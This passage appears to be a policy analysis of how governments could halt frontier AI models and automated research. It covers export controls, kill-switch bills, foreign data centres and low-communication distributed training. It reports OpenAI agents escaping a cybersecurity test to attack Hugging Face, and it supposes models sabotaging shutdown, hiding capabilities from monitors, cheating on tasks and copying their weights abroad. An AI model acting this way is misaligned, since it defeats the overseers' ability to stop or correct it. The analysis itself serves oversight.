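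The government still had some reason to worry about the next jailbreak. Anthropic expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities, though nobody had yet. During the ban, it trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. It is unclear whether the government had wanted that filter all along. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, could not establish what Anthropic had to do to satisfy officials.

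### Whether access to a model is an export

American export law lets the Commerce Department control exports of goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which requires it to get a licence, with immediate effect and without public consultation. The department has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

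Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the June letter. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation about military intelligence users in China, Russia and a few other countries. Lawyers found it hard to see how that regulation could justify a ban on every foreign national. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the order's breadth unprecedented.

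It is harder to say whether using a model counts as exporting it. A customer who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer but not the weights. The department held in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which remain on its website, that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the department declined in a 2016 rule to treat merely potential access to technology as a release of it.

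The government could reply that access might give away some of the technology, because a competitor can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train its own on the answers, a method called distillation. But the export rules don't treat finished software as a deemed export just because an engineer could reverse-engineer its source code, and the two cases are alike according to Harvard Law Review. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) also suggests that some answers might themselves be controlled technology, such as working instructions for a cyberattack. That could justify blocking those answers, but to justify blocking everything, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate them from the rest.

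A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so the court may never rule on the question.

### Research inside Anthropic during the ban

The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees but not its American ones. The National (2026) reports that staff in the US on work visas could not use the models. The letter of 26 June lifted this restriction for Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5, where it presumably continued until 30 June. Foreign staff could still use Opus 4.8 and other older models. NDTV, relaying *The New York Times*, reports that there was confusion inside the company and that many employees still did not know the reason for the order nearly a week later.

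American citizens and permanent residents at Anthropic could lawfully have kept using both models for research. The company announced that it had removed access for "all users" without mentioning its own American staff, and there is no public account of what they did. Some internal use almost certainly continued, because it would have been hard to build and test the new filter without running Fable 5. It is unknown whether automated researchers built on the model also kept writing code and running experiments.

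The order would not have stopped automated AI researchers. Such a researcher is a program, so letting it use a model in Indiana does not release anything to a foreign national. The order also did not restrict American staff from training new models on American chips. Its licence requirement for "in-country transfer" does not cover such training, because in export law the phrase means a change of user or use within a foreign country.

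The same power might reach a research model that nobody outside the company can use. The June letter named Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so the department would have to know that a successor existed and send another letter. Its legal position would then be stronger than it was in June. Rozenshtein considers weights the part of a model that fits export law best, and a developer's own technical staff may work with them directly. The government would therefore have a good argument for barring foreign employees from an unreleased model's weights, but a weak one for barring foreign customers from a public model.

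An order barring foreign staff could slow a company with many foreign researchers, but not halt its work. The order would have less effect as automation advances, because developers that use AI systems to do research need fewer people. It could also make a misaligned model more dangerous. Rozenshtein points out that it might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. It might also exclude some of the people who monitor the model for misbehaviour.

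### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (Lieu, 2026), introduced in the House of Representatives as H.R. 9917, would give the Secretary of Homeland Security powers specific to AI. Acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the secretary would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model's inference, cut off its users and shut it down. If the secretary determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, the government could order the company to do any of these things or take another measure proportionate to the danger.

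The sponsor's draft of 13 July defines a covered company as one that operates an AI system that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, makes "such technology" available to third parties, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. All of New Carlisle would use $100 million of computing in about two and a half days at the $2 an hour assumed earlier for each H100-equivalent. Today's leading models would therefore exceed the $100 million threshold, but a smaller model that AI researchers trained cheaply could fall below it.

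The words "such technology" could exclude internal research. On a narrow reading, a company has to meet the conditions separately for each system, so an unreleased model would be exempt because it has no outside users or revenue. Even Fable 5 would have been exempt in 2026, because it earned nothing in 2025. On a broader reading, a company that qualifies through its commercial products has to be able to stop every large model it runs, released or not. The broader reading fits the bill's purpose better, but a company facing an order would have an incentive to argue for the narrow one.

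The agency could remove the doubt when it updates the definitions, which the bill requires within 90 days and then every year. One factor it would have to consider is the need to cover organisations whose work could advance AI capabilities in national security. That might justify a rule that includes internal use, though a court could object if the agency dropped conditions that Congress wrote into the law.

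The government can also act only after an incident has happened. Qualifying incidents include sabotage of a lawful shutdown, hiding a capability from monitors, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, and loss of control, which means pursuing a goal that the developer or operator did not intend. A research programme that is just advancing too fast for anyone to supervise would not qualify.

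All of these exclude events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The exclusion is generally sensible, because developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests and shouldn't risk a shutdown for finding it. But the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were undergoing a cybersecurity test. The government would argue that the test ended when they left the controlled environment, while OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was a test that went wrong. The draft predates Hugging Face's announcement of the attack by three days, so its drafters probably did not have such a case in mind.

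The draft's list of possible actions names inference but not training. The list is open-ended, though, and "shut down such technology" might cover an unfinished model, so an order to pause training would be defensible after an incident. A company that received an order would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating records. That helps investigators, but it also means the company could restart the model later.

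A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The secretary would have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Stopping the model first and hearing objections later suits an emergency, because the model could do a lot of harm while lawyers argued about whether to stop it.

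A company that defied a shutdown order could be fined up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. Renting New Carlisle costs about $39 million a day at the assumed price, so a company determined to finish a training run might treat the fine as an expense. The bill also lets the Attorney General seek a court injunction, which would be harder to ignore. The government could also be slow to learn of an incident, since a company would have 15 days to report it after becoming aware of it. OpenAI's staff finished shutting down the models involved in the July attack nine days after discovering their connection to it.

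The bill is not law. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and a sponsor would have to introduce it again.

### The British amendment

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and eleven other MPs, from three parties and one independent, proposed a similar power. *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026), amendment NC12 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, would let ministers make regulations allowing the Secretary of State to shut down a data centre or an AI system. The House of Commons had not considered it by early June, and in September the government rejected a kill switch.

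The amendment excludes internal research more clearly than the American bill does. The power applies to AI systems "used or deployed" by a data centre, a phrase the amendment defines as available to many people in the UK or to providers of essential services, such as hospitals and power companies. That definition doesn't cover an unreleased model used by a developer's own staff.

The power to close a whole data centre may not fill this gap, because ministers could use it only in an emergency. The definition of an emergency again requires a system that the data centre has "used or deployed", and that system must also have helped to compromise a computer network in a way that poses a catastrophic risk. If an unreleased model escaped and attacked the electricity grid, ministers would still have to show that the incident met this definition, including that the data centre had "used or deployed"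 the model.

The amendment's preparation requirements do cover data centres used for training. Regulations would have to make operators install shutdown equipment, keep a secure line to ministers and hold regular exercises. A British site could therefore have tested shutdown equipment that nobody had the authority to use on a model being trained there.

The amendment regulates restarting more carefully than the American bill does. A data centre would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent a repeat before resuming work. The Secretary of State would have to explain the order to Parliament within seven days, and the High Court could cancel certain enforcement measures or order compensation.

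The main bill, as the government introduced it in 2025, would give the Secretary of State a broader power to direct regulated organisations to act against threats to national security. It would also bring large data centres under regulation. Because the power does not depend on whether the public can use a model, it might cover internal research that NC12 would not. A data centre ordered under this power to switch off a tenant's research could still dispute whether the power extends that far.

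### The EU's recall power and the newer American bills

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission can request that a company restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

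These powers apply to products. The Act exempts models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Whether it covers large-scale internal use is less clear. One of the Act's introductory recitals suggests that a model used purely for internal processes does not count as being on the market if those processes are not essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. A company whose AI researchers build its next commercial model might not meet the first condition. Even then, the Commission would have difficulty applying a market rule to an unreleased model in Tennessee.

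*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three more recent proposals in the US Congress for regulating the most advanced models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Rep. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That is earlier than anything in the Kill Switch Act, but a model could already be doing research while it awaits approval.

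The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to controlling automated research. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could learn about an unreleased model without waiting for the company to report it. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. To comply, a company might have to slow its AI researchers or postpone a training run. But most of the measures would take 18 months to start, and none of the three proposals is law.

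### Older emergency laws

Without a new statute, a president would have to rely on laws written for other emergencies. Section 706 of the Communications Act allows a president to close radio stations in a national emergency and wired communications during a war or threat of war, but closing the lines into a data centre would not stop training inside it.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block dealings in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. It is poorly suited to stopping a misaligned model that an American company built in the United States. The law also protects trade in "informational materials", and the company that sued in June argued that Fable 5 and its answers are such materials.

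The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress has to renew periodically, might let a president stop research directly. It allows a president to make companies put government orders first and to allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. A president could in principle require Amazon to devote New Carlisle's chips to government work, leaving none for Anthropic's researchers. This would be an odd way to halt a dangerous model, and a court might doubt that it served the purpose of the law. But the power applies to the chips, so it would not matter whether the model was on sale, unreleased or half trained.

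| Source of power | Status in early December 2026 | Model on sale | Internal use | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter | Existing law; June order withdrawn | Worked in June, on doubtful authority | Only by barring foreign staff | Only by barring foreign staff |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill, not law | Yes, after an incident | Open to dispute | Open to dispute |
| UK amendment NC12 | Government rejected a kill switch | Yes, in a catastrophic emergency | No, unless a public model causes the emergency | No, unless a public model causes the emergency |
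| EU AI Act | In force | Yes, in the EU market | Mostly exempt | Exempt before release |
| MONITOR Act | Proposal, not law | Yes, before release | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposal, not law | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes | Perhaps, through limits on growth | Perhaps, through limits on growth |
| Defense Production Act | Existing law, untried for this | Perhaps, by taking the chips | Perhaps, by taking the chips | Perhaps, by taking the chips |

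A president could also act first and look for legal authority later. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful, but only after almost eight weeks. An order to halt an AI system might likewise stay in force long enough to matter. But companies would have to obey it, and a cloud provider that expected to lose a lawsuit from its tenant might wait for a court to rule.

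### Political abuse and the lack of a lawful power

The June order is also the best available evidence that governments will misuse a power to stop AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, describes the dispute that preceded it. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

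Some evidence points the other way. Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026) quotes the president as saying, a week after the order, that the company had "behaved very responsibly". The controls lasted only 18 days. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. Some critics thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. The government's motive remains uncertain, largely because it issued the order in a confidential letter and published no criteria.

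A government can benefit from the threat of an order even after lifting the order. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to new models, form teams to work on shared government priorities, and provide substantial computing power for government testing and research. It said some of this continued earlier work, and early testing is sensible. But a company about to list its shares was in a weak position to refuse. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick had reserved the right to change the licence requirements "should circumstances change".

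All of this happened without a dedicated government power to shut down AI models. Congress had passed no such law by June, so officials used export law, which gave Anthropic fewer protections than most of the new proposals would. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's decisions from most ordinary judicial review. Rozenshtein argues that if Washington is going to switch models on and off, Congress should set meaningful standards and a defined process. Days before the order, Amodei had called for a government power to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism.

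A badly drafted law could still make abuse easier. The Kill Switch Act's definition of loss of control covers any goal that the developer or operator did not intend. Models often cheat on the tasks their developers set them, so an official who wanted to stop a particular company could probably find an incident that qualified. An order to stop would have to be proportionate, but the draft sets no time limit.

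An official who misused a power over internal research would do less immediate harm than one who misused a power over products, but outsiders would find the misuse harder to notice. Customers knew at once when Fable 5 disappeared, and Bloomberg published the letter within four days, whereas an official could halt a company's internal research in secret.

The danger of governments having no legal power to order a halt is harder to show from experience, because OpenAI stopped its own models in July and no government had to force it. If a developer refused, or had lost control of its systems, officials might spend days looking for a law that applied while the model kept running. That seems worse than a mistaken temporary order, because halted research can resume, but nobody can recall a model that has copied itself elsewhere. This argument is much weaker for an indefinite order. An order that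 expired after two weeks unless a judge renewed it would have covered OpenAI's ten-day shutdown.

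## Data centres in other countries

A government that wants to halt research on chips in another country usually needs help from someone there, because the host state controls the police, the power grid and physical access to the site. The government can still give orders to its own companies wherever they work and stop sales of new chips.

### What "sovereign" can mean

Governments and cloud companies use the word "sovereign" for at least three arrangements, and different people can halt the machines in each.

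In a foreign-run cluster, a company from abroad operates machines in the host state. Amazon and Microsoft sell "sovereign" cloud services in Europe this way, with promises about where customers' data will stay. The company can cancel jobs and close accounts from its home country, and its home government can order it to do so. The host state can send police into the building or have the power cut, if its law allows.

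The company that owns a state-backed cluster of imported chips can switch it off, and the host government can tell it to. The country that supplied the chips can refuse to send more. Saudi Arabia's Humain, backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, plans more than 6 gigawatts of such capacity. The Gulf states' projects also depend on international partners, including OpenAI, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) in the Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية.

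A fully domestic cluster uses the host country's own chips, operator and models, so only the host state and its companies can halt it without force. Huawei's campus at Horinger is close to fully domestic. Its site at Wuhu appears to be mixed, because Epoch AI estimates that 83,600 of the roughly 173,000 chips there are Nvidia H20s, a slower chip made for the Chinese market.

### The campus in Abu Dhabi

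The US-backed campus in Abu Dhabi is partly backed by the Emirati state and partly run by foreign companies. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, owns the chips. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. OpenAI, the main tenant, announced in May 2025 that it and Oracle would operate the first cluster, Stargate UAE.

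Stargate UAE should eventually reach 1 gigawatt, within a 5-gigawatt campus, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). In December 2026, G42's subsidiary Khazna finished two buildings for the first 200 MW and began preparing them for use, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. A separate 100 MW site in the emirate of Ajman is also nearly ready, according to Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026).

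If the 200 MW is all IT power and the chips are like those at Abilene, the two buildings will provide about 247,000 H100-equivalents, slightly less than Colossus 1. Under the earlier assumptions, that could run about 148,000 AI researchers. The partners have mainly talked about serving Emirati agencies and businesses, but the same chips could run automated research.

Since Iran attacked data centres in the Gulf, Emirati officials have been planning to spread the later phases of the campus across the country and build some of them underground, according to The Straits Times. If they do, anyone who wanted to shut the project down by hand would have to reach several fortified sites.

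The US government has not published the full terms of the export licences. Under the preliminary agreement of May 2025, the UAE could reportedly import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies. In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, subject to security and reporting requirements. Those chips would draw about 70 MW, only about a third of the power capacity of the first two buildings.

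| Party | What it could stop alone | What could carry on |
|---|---|---|
| US government | OpenAI's and Oracle's work at the site, by ordering the companies to stop; deliveries of new chips | Whatever G42 ran on the installed chips |
| Emirati government and G42 | Everything at the site, by cutting the power | OpenAI's research in other countries |
| Oracle | Accounts and machines that it administers | Machines that G42 took over |
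| OpenAI | Its own models and jobs | Other tenants' work, and any model G42 installed |

In an ordinary emergency, all the parties would probably want the same thing, and OpenAI could stop its own model in minutes. A shutdown would be less certain if Washington ordered OpenAI to stop a model in Abu Dhabi and Emirati officials wanted to keep it running. OpenAI could delete the weights remotely only while it was still connected. If G42 cut the connection first, it would have the chips and an encrypted copy of the model, with plenty of time to try to break the encryption. American officials could then threaten to withhold the chips for the next 4.8 gigawatts. That threat is strong while the campus is mostly unbuilt, but it would be weaker once the campus is finished.

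Abu Dhabi may also gain some influence over OpenAI's work elsewhere. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that regional funds were in talks, but only in talks, to join a financing round of $20 to $30 billion. A large investor can make a halt more or less attractive to a company, but it cannot stop a computing job itself.

### Who can halt a developer in China

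Ownership of China's data centres is divided among many companies. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 1,000 data centres run by over 60 operators, with a total capacity of over 24 gigawatts. The figure for the United States is 56 gigawatts, and both include ordinary data centres as well as AI sites. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses about a fifth of the Chinese capacity and rents most of that from other companies, according to ServerNews' *ByteDance заняла пятую часть мощностей дата-центров в КНР* (2026). A Chinese developer and its landlord therefore have much the same separate controls as Anthropic and Amazon.

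China differs from Western countries in what the state can make companies do. Its 2023 rules on generative AI, like most Western laws, cover services offered to the public and exempt models that a company keeps to itself. But officials have other ways to stop a company. The cybersecurity law lets the authorities restrict network traffic in a region during a serious security incident, with approval from the central government. State-owned companies run the electricity grid and the main telecoms networks. Companies with enough Communist Party members have an internal party organisation, and since 2021 a state-backed investor has held 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and a seat on its board.

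Chinese regulators have halted large private businesses at short notice. In November 2020 they stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to begin. The sale would have been the largest in history. A company given such an order has little hope that a court will suspend it, so the decision and delivery steps of the stopping time are shorter than in the United States.

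China's 2021 campaign against bitcoin mining is the closest precedent for halting computing itself. Officials in Sichuan province gave power companies two days to cut off 26 suspected mines. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of the world's bitcoin mining fell from 44% in May to practically nothing in July, but was back above 20% in September. Some miners had probably hidden their location and never stopped. A campus like Horinger would be far harder to hide than a shed of mining machines, although a few thousand AI chips might not be.

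There is no public record of Beijing halting a developer's internal AI research, so its power to do so is inferred from other industries. Officials would also need to know that something was wrong, and a developer that feared being closed down would have a reason not to tell them. Chinese officials might also hesitate for the same competitive reasons as their American counterparts. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) puts China's AI building programme at only 15 to 20% of American investment.

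### Chinese research on rented chips abroad

Because American export controls keep the best Nvidia chips out of China, Chinese developers rent them elsewhere. A common compromise is to train models abroad, where the chips are better, and run them at home, as 华尔街见闻's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* explains. In July 2026 White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, of training on a cluster of Nvidia GB300s in Thailand. Renting the chips was not generally illegal at the time.

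Some of these deals are large. Tencent agreed to pay Oracle about $7 billion over five years to use about 100,000 advanced chips in Southeast Asia, and ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200s in Malaysia, according to 虎嗅网's *华为芯片接连突破，国产模型四处找货* (2026). ByteDance's B200s would provide about 82,000 H100-equivalents, as much as all of Horinger.

It is often unclear who uses a data centre in another country. In *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia*, Faisal (2026) relays a *New York Times* finding that companies with Chinese part-owners or customers built at least 29 of 85 large data centres in four Southeast Asian countries. The newspaper also reported that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor building owned by the Malaysian group YTL, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*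 (2026).

Three governments have some control over a cluster like Tencent's. China can order Tencent to stop its computing jobs, the United States can order Oracle to close the account, and the host country can cut the power. The United States has partial control over a model Tencent trains there only until Tencent copies the weights to China. After that, closing the foreign cluster would stop further training there but would not stop Tencent from using the model.

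### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Commerce Department's long-standing view was that remote use is not an export, and this covered rented chips too, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore lawfully buy Nvidia chips and let a Chinese company use them remotely.

A new rule narrows that gap by regulating the chips instead of the rental. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule applies worldwide, and it can apply when a data centre changes what it does with chips it already has.

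"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 1,979 × 8, or 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. That many chips would need little more than a megawatt and could run about 3,800 AI researchers under the earlier assumptions. Splitting the work between buildings does not avoid the limit if the sites share their workloads over a network.

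According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data centre that already serves a customer covered by the rule has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but largely exempts buyers with an American parent company. This favours American-owned clusters in those countries over independent ones.

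The rule gives the US government only limited power to halt research. The government can threaten to block a Malaysian operator's next delivery, and perhaps prosecute the operator, but the machines stay on unless the operator turns them off. The law firm Morrison Foerster also considers the department's claims about the legality of older deployments "contestable". A bill to treat remote access as an export would give the department firmer authority. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but it was still before the Senate in August.

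The US Commerce Department's export control bureau says the remote-access provision is meant to prevent companies from getting round the restrictions on shipping chips (BIS, 2026). Safety is not part of that purpose, so the provision would require a licence for a harmless Chinese project but not for an American project of the same size running a misaligned model in Johor.

Moonshot responded within days by dropping a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips at a data centre in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. That sum would rent about 2,400 Nvidia B300 chips for a year at the late-November price of $7.19 an hour. Earlier in the month, the company had reportedly been looking for capacity in Europe (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). The rule also covers Europe,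 so moving to another host country would no longer be a lawful way to avoid it.

Anonymous sources familiar with Moonshot's plans told reporters that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. That would slow the company substantially but not halt it. Chips are only part of the problem for Chinese developers. Z.AI's next flagship model is late partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation, according to The Business Times. Z.AI has released an improved version of an existing model with 750 billion weights, which it says performs like models about three times the size. Better design can evidently make up for some of the lost computing.

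The chips that Moonshot gave up will soon be used again. Data centre operators in Asia have begun approaching American customers to replace their Chinese ones.

### Withholding supplies and switching off machines

A foreign government's influence over a data centre usually comes from its ability to withhold goods and services such as new chips, spare parts, software updates and technical support. Withholding these takes effect slowly, because installed chips normally keep working without their maker's permission.

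Meta's training of Llama 3 gives a rough idea of how slowly a data centre would lose chips it could not replace. In 54 days on 16,384 H100s, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training about 200 times. If every fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 8% of its chips a year. At that rate, a site that got no replacements would still have more than four-fifths of its chips after two years and about two-thirds after five. Many faults need only a restart, so the real decline would probably be slower.

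The site would fall behind its competitors much sooner. If the computing capacity of the largest site keeps doubling every seven months, it will be about 11 times higher in two years. Cutting off supplies can therefore keep a country from leading in AI research. It is much less effective against a dangerous model already running on the installed chips, because the model remains just as dangerous when others build bigger clusters.

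Switching off installed machines takes effect immediately, but it usually requires the host country's consent. The main exception is a cluster that a foreign company administers remotely. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner under EU sanctions, and restored them about a week later, after Nayara sued. A cloud provider could similarly lock a customer out of the chips it rents. But the host country could end the provider's control by having technicians on site disconnect the machines from the provider's network and reinstall their software.

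### The search for independence

The June 2026 order against Anthropic gave other governments a reason to want capacity that Washington could not switch off. Hogg (2026) argues in *Anthropic's AI shutdown and the risk to Canada's data centres* that Washington's ability to do so has become an investment risk for Canadian provinces that are betting on data centres. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, told ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that Britain gives other powers "an effective kill switch" over its infrastructure by relying on foreign technology. In a survey by the Swiss company Proton, 74% of respondents were worried about losing access to services. Civo and Proton both gain from this worry because they sell alternatives to American services, but the order showed that the worry has some basis.

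The order withdrew Fable 5 itself, so even a Canadian data centre full of Nvidia chips would have lost access to it. To be independent, a state needs both data centres and a model that nobody can withdraw. It could train its own model or download one of the strong models whose weights Chinese developers have published.

The opposing view is that most states will remain dependent whatever they build, because they would only replace their reliance on American models with reliance on American chips. The Gulf projects support this view, since even very rich states have had to accept Washington's conditions. China's experience also supports it, although China has tried harder than anyone to replace foreign technology. Huawei may supply more than half of China's AI chips in 2026, against about 8% for Nvidia, according to a Bernstein forecast quoted by 虎嗅网. In September, DeepSeek published a set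 of software tools for Huawei's chips. Yet Chinese developers were still looking for Nvidia chips abroad, because domestic factories could not supply enough chips.

Both views can be right because they concern different amounts of computing. Without American chips, few states could fill the campuses needed to lead the world in AI research, but a dangerous amount of research may need far less computing. Many governments could buy the few thousand chips that 10,000 AI researchers would need. By the earlier arithmetic, Horinger could run nearly 50,000 AI researchers and still have 71,000 H100-equivalents left for experiments and training, and that research could continue even if Washington closed every Chinese cluster abroad.

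Each new independent site adds a government that can halt research on its own territory, but leaves every other government able to halt less of the research outside its borders. A state that can shut down its own data centre can act against a misaligned model there without waiting for a foreign company. It is also safer from a political order like the one in June. But if the same model, or research of the same kind, is running in several independent countries, all of them have to agree to stop it.

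If each state had a 90% chance of agreeing to stop in time, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would stop would be 73% for three states and 35% for ten. Real governments influence one another, so a clear warning could persuade most of them at once, but a dispute between two powers could just as easily keep several from acting. The United States would have more influence over states that still needed its chips, but a threat to withhold the next delivery would take months or years to have an effect, and a model might copy its weights elsewhere within hours.

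## Research spread over many sites

People use the word "distributed" for three arrangements. One company can link its own large data centres to train a single model. Many independent owners can pool their chips over the internet for the same purpose. Or separate AI researchers can work on separate machines and exchange only results, such as code and measurements.

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), Kryś, Sharma and Egan point out that training in one huge data centre is convenient for governments, because such a site is easy to detect and few companies have one. Spreading the work across many sites makes closing any one of them less effective. Whether someone can still stop all of it depends mostly on who coordinates the machines.

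### Why ordinary training needs fast links

In ordinary training, groups of chips hold identical copies of the model and work on different data. Each group calculates a proposed change to every weight, called a gradient, and the groups average their gradients before any takes the next step. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that the chips update one another several times a second.

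Chips in the same server exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, and servers in the same data centre exchange tens of gigabytes. A home internet connection uploads less than a hundredth of a gigabyte a second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that ordinary training of a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, would take about 5,000 years over home connections.

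### Training with little communication

Most current methods build on DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a fixed number of steps, typically 500.
3. Each site compares its new weights with the ones it started from. The difference is its update.
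4. The sites average their updates and apply the result to the shared model.
5. Every site receives the new shared model, and the next round begins.

In its simplest form, with *k* sites, the fourth step is

new weights = old weights − *α* × (sum of (old weights − site's weights)) ÷ *k*,

where *α* sets how far the shared model moves. If *α* is 1, the new model is just the average of the sites' models. DiLoCo adds momentum, which carries part of the previous rounds' movement into the next one.

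With eight sites, DiLoCo needed 500 times less communication than ordinary training on the same amount of data, and the resulting model predicted text slightly better. But the largest model in these tests had only 400 million weights. The method also becomes less efficient with more sites. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight reduces performance as much as cutting the training compute by a third, and a simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing as one central site.

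Later methods also compress the updates. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how volunteers trained a model with 72 billion weights over ordinary internet connections. After 30 steps alone, each participant divided its update into blocks of 4,096 values and sent only the 64 largest in each block. Each value sent took 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position. The participant added most of what it had not sent to its next update, so small changes could still get through eventually.

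| Data each participant sends | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One full update | 72 billion × 32 bits | 288 GB |
| Ordinary training, 30 steps | 30 × 288 GB | 8,640 GB |
| One compressed update | (72 billion ÷ 4,096) × 64 × 14 bits | 2 GB |

Each compressed update replaces 30 full ones and is 146 times smaller than a single full update, so participants sent about 4,400 times less data. They trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so their chips were busy almost 95% of the time.

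### One company's linked sites

A large company can avoid most of these compromises by laying its own fibre. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt training run at 23 sites in the eastern United States, each next to a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. About 4,800 km of fibre would connect them. The run would use 100 times as much computing as Grok 4's training and take about 100 days.

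The plan uses ordinary training, in which the data centres exchange data after every step. Each step would take almost five seconds, because such a large run processes an enormous batch at once. A signal would take 24 milliseconds to cross the network, and with enough fibre the whole exchange would take under a quarter of a second, lengthening the run by at most 5%. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

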